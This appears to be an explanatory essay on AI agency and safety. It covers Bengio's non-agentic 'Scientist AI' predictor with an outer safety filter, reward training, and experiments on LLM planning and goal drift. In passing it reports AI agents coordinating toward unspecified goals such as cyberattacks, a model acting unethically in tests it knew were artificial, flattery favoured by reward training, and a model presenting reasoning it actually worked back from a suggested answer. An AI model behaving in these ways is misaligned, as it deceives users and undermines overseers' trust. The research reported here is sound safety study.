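In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without pursuing goals. It could help researchers and check what AI agents were about to do. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative to today's leading AI models.

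Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design with three stages:

1. Before training, software relabels most text as something that somebody said. "X" becomes "this author wrote X", so that the system treats a plea not to be shut down as evidence about its author rather than as something to imitate.
2. The system learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Nothing in its training may depend on what happens when people use its predictions. Developers may not even keep the version that proves most accurate after release, since it might have made its own predictions come true.
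3. A separate program decides what to release or do. It asks the predictor how much an answer or action would raise the risk of harm, and holds it back if the increase is above a set limit.

In the bank example, the predictor would estimate what would follow from publishing each forecast, and the outer program would choose between the accurate forecasts by criteria that people had written down and could inspect. Separate components would then apply the two rules of FixDT. Bengio and colleagues' proposal depends on keeping prediction separate from decision, so they do not claim that prediction can replace decision.

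A critic may worry that a system trained to be accurate would start trying to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training would never reward this. They accept that a dangerous predictor could still emerge by accident, but they think it unlikely, because it would have to underestimate the same danger consistently across many questions. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

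P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For example, if at most one predictor in a million were dangerous at any level of error and training multiplied this by at most 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but don't measure either, so the formula shows what they would need to establish but doesn't yet show how safe the system would be.

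They also concede that a predictor might have beliefs it could not put into words, which its stated reasoning would leave out. And if someone did whatever the predictor's answers favoured, that person and the predictor together would arguably be an agent. Bengio and colleagues can answer that the predictor still selects its answers for their truth, while the user supplies the goal. Their guarantee does not cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

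The 2026 paper sets requirements for the relabelling but gives no finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system. For example, if an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would estimate the consequences, but the system would also need independent checks and operational controls.

### Language models as self-predictors

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text that people wrote, then reward it for replies that people or other programs rate highly. Bengio and colleagues think the first stage teaches models to imitate human drives and the second favours replies that influence people, such as flattery. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio describes incidents in which AI agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

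A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text, and the model uses the extended text to predict the next one. If the text contains an instruction to buy shares and other software carries it out, the prediction has led to an action.

Some people think that a language model's agency consists only of prediction. On their view, an action is a prediction that comes true because the agent makes it, and a goal is an outcome that the agent expects and that depends on such actions. For example, they would say that you pick up a glass of water because you predict that you will, and that quenching your thirst is a goal because you expect it to happen and it depends on your picking up the glass. Similarly, a language model predicts what would fit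 the situation described so far, and its prediction becomes what it does.

This view could explain why models behave inconsistently in tests. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaved unethically even when it recognised that a situation was artificial. It did so more often when it took the situation for a puzzle or a game than for a trap. A model that continues whatever story it is given would behave this way, but so would a model with the stable goal of doing what its testers want, since testers want different things in a game than in a trap.

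A more basic difficulty is that any prediction a model makes about its next word will be accurate. If it gives "buy" a probability of 70%, it will write "buy" 70% of the time, and the same holds if it gives "buy" 20%. Demski makes the same point about motors that copy a robot's probabilities. The model's earlier training therefore determines what it does, by making some words more probable than others, because accuracy about itself cannot.

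### What reward training adds

In a common form of reward training, developers maximise the model's average reward minus β times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The result is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model gives two replies a probability of 50% each, the first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0, and β is 0.5. The probability of the first reply rises to 88%. If it had started at 1%, it would have risen to only about 7%.

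Reward training adds evaluation to the process that shapes the model. The training text did not contain the rewards, so someone had to judge which replies were better, and a different judge would have produced a different model from the same text. The trained model still produces probabilities, so one could say that it now predicts the replies of a speaker who earns high rewards, but the judge determined which replies earned them.

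The model may or may not evaluate its options when it acts. It does not need to use the rewards again after training, just as a program that has learned rock, paper, scissors by policy gradient can play without estimating the value of each move. Researchers could test whether the model evaluates its options by changing what it should aim for without retraining it, following the logic of the devaluation experiments on rats.

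### Finding the best option and taking another

A model's stated evaluation does not always determine what it does. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked language models to press buttons that gave different average rewards. To do well over 50 presses, a model has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as the one with the highest average reward so far. A standard method, UCB, scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often.

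The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when it had done so, it more often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) than the one its calculation favoured (21%). (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the first figure.)

A simpler explanation for this than weakness of will is that training on text can teach a model to write correct calculations and to repeat choices that have worked, without making its choices depend on its calculations. The smallest version of the model, Gemma 2 2B, often copied the most frequent choice in its history, regardless of the reward. When one choice had appeared many times, the 2B version repeated it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B version.

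Reward training reduced the smallest model's copying from 70% to 35% in a test with up to ten repetitions. An extra reward for pressing new buttons raised the share of buttons that models tried from 50% to 70%. Without further training, the 27B version did almost as well as UCB when the researchers made it try every button first. It could therefore act on what it knew about the buttons' rewards but was poor at seeking out information. The experiment shows that a model can write down which option is best without deciding on it. It provides little evidence about commitment, because the model never settled on the option that it then failed to take.

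A model's internal activity can show whether it has settled on something before writing it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that before the model began a second line that had to rhyme with "grab it", its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

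The researchers also gave the model a calculation it couldn't do, along with a user's suggested answer. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it, but wrote out the steps as if they had produced the answer.

The couplets are better evidence of planning than anything a model writes about its plans, because changing the model's internal activity changed the line. The model chose its earlier words to suit the last one, much as Davidson already intended to write the "c" in "action" while writing the "a". But a prediction of the line's ending could guide the earlier words in the same way. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would keep to its chosen ending if a better one became available, as Bratman's account of commitment would require.

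### Keeping to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether models keep pursuing a goal over a long task. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The researchers measured goal drift by comparing the model's investments with those it made without this pressure. For example, a model that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, had a drift of 0.2.

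When the goal was stated simply, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced it significantly. In a harder test, models had to pursue profit until the fund had grown large enough, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16. Models were worse at selling shares that no longer suited their goal than at not buying more of them.

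One explanation is that the models copied their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the models' earlier messages with random text, drift increased with the amount of random text. Most correlations with the models' original drift were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

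*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. When these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest test, which involved a change of goal and 42 steps by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

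The gap between judgement and action is clearer here than in the button experiment, because the models partly acted on the goal they had identified. Persistence is also shown to be weak evidence of commitment, since a model that carries on another model's mistakes is persisting with something it never decided to do. Aenugu and O'Doherty's idea of momentum fits this better than Bratman's idea of a plan, although a model copying text need not have built up any reinforcement along the way.

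Menon and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles devaluation. After a model had maximised profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions so that it had to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

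The models that switched did not need new rewards to change their behaviour, so they weren't just repeating a habit. Someone who thinks the models act by self-prediction can say that the new instructions changed what they predicted an obedient assistant would do. That is possible, but the instructions would then function as a goal, since they change which action the model takes without changing its information about the shares. Copying what came before explains why the other models did not switch and why Qwen3-235B also adopted GPT-4o mini's mistakes, so not switching isn't good evidence that a model was more committed.

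Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success does not show that it held on to its goal, because its instructions remained in its input and it could have reread them at every step. A written instruction can serve as a record of a plan, like the one OASIS kept for landing aircraft, but commitment also requires a rule for when to reconsider. Researchers could test for commitment by letting a model choose its own plan, then removing the record of the choice or offering a slightly better alternative.

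### A proposed test of agency

*Active Inference* proposes looking for agency in a system's internal workings. It counts an action as agentic if the action comes from the system's beliefs and preferences, follows rationally from them, and can be traced back to them by an observer. It also suggests measuring degrees of agency by "empowerment", the most information that a system's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next.

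The paper illustrates this with a simulated maze. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an electric shock is on the other side. The agent can go to either side, where it will be stuck, or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. In this maze, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart in advance.

| Position | Results it can tell apart | Empowerment |
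|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 (the cue, or a gamble on either side) | 1 bit |
| Stuck on one side | 1 | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

This measures how much control an agent has, but not whether it evaluates or decides. An agent that wanted cheese, one that wanted shocks and one that wanted nothing would all have 1.585 bits of empowerment after visiting the cue. The paper also considers counting only the actions that an agent would take given its preferences. By that measure, an agent that chose well, always going to the cue and then to the cheese, would have no empowerment.

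The proposal's three criteria are more useful for telling prediction from decision, because they require preferences as well as beliefs. They are easy to apply in the maze, where the researchers wrote the agent's beliefs and preferences into separate parts of the model. The paper doesn't test a language model. Developers don't write a language model's preferences into a separate part, so researchers would have to infer them, for example by changing the model's goal but not its information, as Menon and colleagues did.
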